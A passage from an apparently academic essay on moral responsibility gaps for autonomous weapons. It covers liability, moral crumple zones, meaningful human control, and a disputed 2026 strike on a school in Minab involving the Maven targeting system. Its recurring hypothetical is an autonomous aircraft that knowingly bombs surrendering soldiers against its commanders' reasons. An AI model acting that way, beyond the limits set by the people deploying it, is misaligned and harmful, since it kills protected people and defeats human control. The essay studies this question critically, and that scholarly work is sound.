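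International rules might do more. Bode et al. (2023) thought much would depend on whether a group of states would lead a process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text's legal status matters a great deal on Bovens's definition, because a state that ignored a nonbinding text might have to explain itself but would face few formal consequences.

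### The strike on a school in Minab

A strike in the 2026 war on Iran is a useful case for testing Noorman and Johnson's account, although they wrote twelve years earlier and so did not discuss it themselves. Software's role in the strike is disputed.

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

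Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026) in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

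Maven raises questions about responsibility even though it is much closer to technology that supports human decisions than to a military robot like a drone. Johnson had presented that kind of technology as an alternative to giving robots more autonomy.

If the press reports are right, there are many people to question, including whoever was supposed to keep the intelligence up to date, whoever received the warnings, and whoever decided how far to rely on the software. Commanders also chose the pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every minute and a half, but many teams may have been working at once, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school.

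Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision identifies one of these people. It leaves open what that person knew, how much time they had and whether they could have found out that the building was a school. His other statement suggests a problem with the division of tasks, because a company that does not know how the military used its model can give little account of what the model did. A forum would therefore need the military's records. Palantir's statement is similarly hard to assess, because an absence of evidence means little until investigators have published what they looked at.

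None of this requires a machine that escaped human control. On the public evidence, the people involved may all have been able to act differently. Nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not given anyone outside it an explanation, which is the first step in Bovens's account.

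## Does the argument close the responsibility gap?

Johnson accepts that a responsibility gap may come with more autonomous technologies. She calls the idea of a technology for which no human can be responsible "misguided" rather than incoherent. She holds that a gap would result from human choices, not from the nature of the technology.

Sparrow could accept all of this. He wants armies to refuse autonomous weapons, so he must think they have a choice. He denies that an army can use these weapons and still fairly hold someone responsible for what the weapons do. The harder test for Noorman and Johnson is therefore whether they can identify someone who is fairly held responsible once an army has deployed the weapon.

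### Who would answer for the surrendering soldiers?

In Sparrow's case, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who are surrendering. On Noorman and Johnson's account, an inquiry would have plenty of people to question:

- The developers would have to explain how far the aircraft could revise its own values, and how they tested its behaviour towards people who surrender.
- The officials who approved it would have to explain why they thought it was safe.
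- The commander would have to explain why they sent it against troops who might surrender, who was monitoring it and whether anyone could call it back.

Each of these people answers for their own decisions, but none of them answers for the decision to bomb the soldiers, because none of them made it. If they all have good explanations, the inquiry will have done everything that Bovens's definition of accountability requires and found that nobody did anything wrong. The soldiers' relatives would know how the attack happened but have no one to blame for it.

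*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025) proposes separating these problems into "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and "control misalignments", where the problem is with control itself. An inquiry could close an epistemic gap, but it could not give anyone control they lacked at the time.

Perhaps not everyone would have a good explanation. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) discuss a mathematical framework for identifying tasks that a machine can learn to do with a high probability of making only small errors. They point out that the machine could still cause a disaster on the rare occasions when it departs from what it was supposed to learn. A commander who knew only that the aircraft seldom made mistakes would not know that one of them might be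 a massacre, and sending it out on that basis looks reckless.

But caution can also lead to deaths. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise but less proven AI system, and relies on a less discriminating human process, accepts avoidable harm. If so, deploying a weapon that nobody can fully predict might sometimes be the right decision. In those cases nobody would have been reckless, and the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes would reopen.

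### Deploying a weapon and killing a particular person

Being responsible for deploying a risky weapon is not obviously the same as being to blame for a particular killing. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, thinks many attempts to close the gap overlook this. People who worry about the gap want to know whether someone who used the weapon is morally responsible, after the event, for what it did. An engineer's duty to design it well doesn't answer that question. The maker of an ordinary weapon is responsible for its safety, but this does not replace the responsibility of the person who fires it.

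Oimann also observes that autonomous weapons blur the line between developers and users, because developers make some of the targeting decisions that users alone used to make. Noorman and Johnson could use this as a partial reply. Someone who opened the black box might find that a programmer had, in effect, chosen a class of targets, but would still have to explain how that makes the programmer responsible for a particular death.

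Deployment and killing are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives the example of someone who fires blindly into the air. The shooter cannot control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and is grossly negligent in firing it. Most people would blame the shooter for any resulting deaths, not only for pulling the trigger. Similarly, if sending out the aircraft was reckless, the commander can be to blame for the deaths.

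The objection is therefore strongest when the deployment was reasonable. Some philosophers say any deaths are then accidents. Oimann describes an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Engineers have to build the bridge to an agreed standard, but if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, perhaps no one is responsible. This seems right for a weapon that mistakes a lorry for a tank despite everyone's precautions. It is much harder to accept for Sparrow's aircraft, which understood that the soldiers were surrendering and killed them anyway.

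### Can liability replace blame?

Johnson reports that Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, respond to the gap by rejecting the control requirement. They say that people already assign responsibility in ways that do not depend on control, and Johnson gives strict liability as an example. She also cites Peter Asaro's work on how existing law, including product liability and the law of agency, might apply to machines that learn.

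In their earlier paper, Marino and Tamburrini compare the makers of learning robots to parents, pet owners and factory owners, who can all be liable for damage without a clear causal chain leading back to them. The justification for holding producers liable is that whoever expects to profit from an activity should also bear its costs. A society that adopted this approach would decide which kinds of damage it could tolerate and how to distribute compensation, without first having to find someone blameworthy.

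These practices show that it can be fair to make people pay for what they did not control, but not that it is fair to blame them for it. A factory owner who compensates an injured worker under strict liability may have done nothing wrong, and the court does not have to find otherwise. Control would matter if the court sent the owner to prison for murder. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a similar distinction between strict liability, which requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, and criminal responsibility, which usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

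Marino and Tamburrini seem to accept this. They write that the alleged gap "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only" and bridge it by moving from moral responsibility to liability. That may be a sensible way to deal with a household robot that breaks a window, but Sparrow was asking who should stand trial for a war crime.

Johnson also mentions Nagenborg and colleagues, who argue that engineers are professionally responsible for the machines they build, even those they can't control. This is closer to moral blame, because an engineer who releases a dangerous machine breaks a professional duty, but the blame is still for releasing the machine.

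Oimann objects that compensation leaves what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". People tend to want to punish whoever does serious harm, but when a robot does it, there may be no suitable person to punish. Danaher may be right about the psychology, but wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves it. Johnson's reply to Hellström relies on a similar point. If nobody deserves punishment, it is better to leave the desire for it unsatisfied. Sparrow can still reply that armies shouldn't use weapons that regularly leave victims' families with nobody to punish.

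### Blame can fall on the wrong person

In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman describes the negotiations that determine who is "considered to be responsible". Describing how a community settles on someone does not show that it has settled on the right person, and the parties to a negotiation are rarely equally powerful.

Johnson recognises part of this problem. She says that if people accept robots nobody understands, it will be because certain actors pushed for them, enrolled others in their way of thinking and "won the day". The same could happen in a dispute over blame. A defence ministry and its contractors have lawyers, technical records and a say in the inquiry's terms, while a junior operator has very little.

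The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one likely result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology. Suppose a drone flies itself until something goes wrong, and the operator then has ten seconds to make sense of a confusing display. An inquiry might look no further than the operator's authority to intervene.

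Even a pilot in the cockpit may control less than people assume. Oimann describes research by Merel Ekelhof on an F-16 attacking a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other personnel plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area, enters the coordinates and presses the switch, and a computer suggests when to press it. Blaming only the pilot for a badly chosen target would ignore most of the people who chose it.

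In a moral crumple zone, someone does get the blame, so it isn't a responsibility gap. People who worry only about gaps could make the problem worse by insisting that there must always be a human to hold responsible. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, warns against both misplacing responsibility and making an accountability gap inevitable. It also points out that many states are combining AI with human teams, not simply replacing soldiers with a single automated weapon. An inquiry can question more people when a team is involved, but the team's members can also blame one another.

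Noorman and Johnson can readily notice a moral crumple zone because they would ask who designed the display and who decided that one person could monitor the drone. They also need a standard of fairness to call the result unjust.

Johnson wants to keep humans responsible mainly because this puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable. She also worries that talk of an inevitable responsibility gap will make people comfortable with it and distract them from designing machines for which humans can be responsible. She thinks people have good reason to resist a future in which nobody is responsible for technologies with a powerful role in their lives.

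The argument about pressure supplies part of the missing standard. If the purpose is to make machines safer, responsibility should go to people who can change how the machines work, and an operator with a bad display usually can't. This is a good reason not to hold only the operator responsible. Punishing an innocent engineer might also make other engineers more careful, but it would still be unfair. To rule this out, Johnson would need something like the control requirement, at least as a limit on whom people may blame. She could then keep strict liability for compensation while requiring control for punishment.

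### Going up the chain of command

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military already has a suitable way to assign responsibility. The chain of command distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits what each of them may do. If autonomous weapons operate within it, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what the weapons do.

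Appealing to the chain of command is more specific than Noorman and Johnson's general account. The chain of command is an existing responsibility practice, with ranks, orders and courts, so people would not have to negotiate everything from scratch for each new weapon. It also assigns responsibility to superiors, which makes it harder to leave all the blame with an operator.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, repeat Noorman and Johnson's criticism that Sparrow treats autonomy as a black box. They also quote Schulzke's point that even a robot that learns can act only within a range set by its initial programming. They conclude that people can reasonably hold developers and commanders responsible, and that the neglected problem is the remote operator, who may become morally and emotionally disengaged.

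Programming does limit what a robot can do, but that alone doesn't close the responsibility gap. The rules of chess limit a chess program's moves, yet its programmer still can't predict them. The relevant limits are those that exclude the actions that would be crimes. Sparrow's case would not arise if the aircraft's developers had made it unable to attack people who surrender, but limits on its other actions would not prevent such an attack.

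Oimann raises further problems for command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes:

- To hold a commander fairly responsible, one has to show that they knew, or should have known, that a particular bad outcome was likely. Complex software makes this hard to prove.
- Commanders normally train their subordinates. With autonomous weapons, people far from the battlefield do most of the work of shaping how the weapon behaves.
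- The doctrine depends on a subordinate having done wrong, and some lawyers argue that a machine can't do wrong because it can't act consciously.

This makes it harder to convict a commander for what the machine did, but an army can still require commanders to explain themselves.

### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) offer a more direct solution. They agree with Sparrow that nobody can fairly blame the programmers or meaningfully punish the robot. They propose that a general or a president should sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do. Accepting this would be a condition of holding the office.

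Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming someone who did not cause the harm resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes the difference. They compare the officer to a ship's captain who accepts blame for the actions of officers under her command, even when nobody can trace those actions to her. Someone who would face punishment for a massacre has a strong reason to check that the robots behave properly, and to refuse to deploy them if they might not. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If none would, that might be enough to stop the development of these weapons.

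The blank check is a negotiated responsibility practice with a clear fairness rule that nobody takes the blame without agreeing to it. This would protect the drone operator in a moral crumple zone, provided the operator could really refuse. Champagne and Tonkens say a forced signature would not count, and whoever forced it would arguably be responsible instead. In an army, though, an officer might sign because refusing would end their career, and it would be hard to show that anyone had forced them.

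Consent also doesn't establish as much as Champagne and Tonkens need. If a man agrees to go to prison for any murder his brother commits, he has accepted a punishment, but he hasn't murdered anyone. Champagne and Tonkens would reply that responsibility doesn't always require having caused the act. That is plausible when responsibility means resigning, apologising or paying compensation, but less plausible when it means a war crimes conviction. The officer might well deserve blame for accepting responsibility in advance for a machine that could massacre prisoners, but the blame would then be for recklessness, and the signature would mainly be evidence of it.

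### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats had widely adopted without agreeing on what it meant. Having a person present isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or who misunderstands what the system can do, does not control an attack in any way that matters morally.

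Their account draws on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process behind them is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two design requirements:

1. **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
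2. **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person also needs a proper moral understanding of what the system is doing.

Sparrow's aircraft fails the tracking condition. Its commanders, if they were decent, had an overriding reason not to kill surrendering soldiers, and the aircraft didn't respond to that reason. The operator with the confusing display may fail the tracing condition, because an operator can be next in line without understanding what the system is doing.

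Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Noorman and Johnson that people should deal with responsibility early in a technology's development, but they limit what people can negotiate. However strong the political will to hold somebody responsible, they say, doing so may be unfair and hard to enforce in court if that person lacked the relevant kind of control. Johnson's account lacked this standard. People can use it to decide when not to deploy a weapon, but not to identify a culprit if an army ignores the requirements and deploys one anyway. The army would be to blame for ignoring them, which again raises the question of whether it is also to blame for the killing.

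### Wood: control before launch

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat cannot detect that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warmer room, but the person who set it still controls it. If the visitor falls ill, the problem is that the host forgot to turn up the heating. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to follow moral reasons, because it does not expect weapons to make decisions.

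Wood thinks people can control a weapon they cannot call back if they set its limits before launch. Suppose an anti-tank weapon finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, and can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. They can also limit its range and flying time, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood calls a weapon used competently in this way "will-extending", because it carries out what its user decided.

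This is close to Noorman and Johnson's approach of asking who gave the machine which tasks and within what limits. But Wood concludes that software that advises humans, Johnson's alternative to greater autonomy, may leave the person making the final decision with less control than a commander who carefully planned the launch of an autonomous weapon. When a computer recommends a target first, a tired analyst may approve it simply by deferring to the computer. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading". If press reports of over-reliance on AI before the Minab strike are right, such deference was part of what went wrong there.

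Wood's argument depends on states and soldiers acting in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which Wood thinks armies probably should not use at all. Matthias's Mars vehicle was this kind of machine. Wood therefore gives a good account of responsibility for weapons whose limits people set in advance, but mostly does not address Matthias's argument.

### An older disagreement about responsibility

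In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the debate repeats older disputes in philosophy. They focus on how much the "reactive attitudes", P. F. Strawson's name for responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, should matter in a theory of responsibility. They conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

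The older dispute is about whether responsibility or the practice of blaming comes first. Some philosophers think people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew, and that blame is fair only when it fits those facts. Others think practices of blaming and excusing come first, and that being responsible means having a certain place in them. Matthias and Sparrow argue from the first view, since they look for control, find none and conclude that nobody is responsible. Noorman and Johnson are closer to the second view.

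If a community's practices determine who is responsible, a community that blamed commanders for everything their weapons did might be cruel or unwise, but it would not be mistaken about any independent fact. No negotiation could make a blameless commander blameworthy, however, if responsibility is determined by facts about control. Johnson does not consistently take either side. She writes that social norms and expectations constitute responsibility arrangements, but when Hellström appeals to people's tendency to blame robots, she asks what would justify that tendency. She would have to ask the same about blaming a commander.
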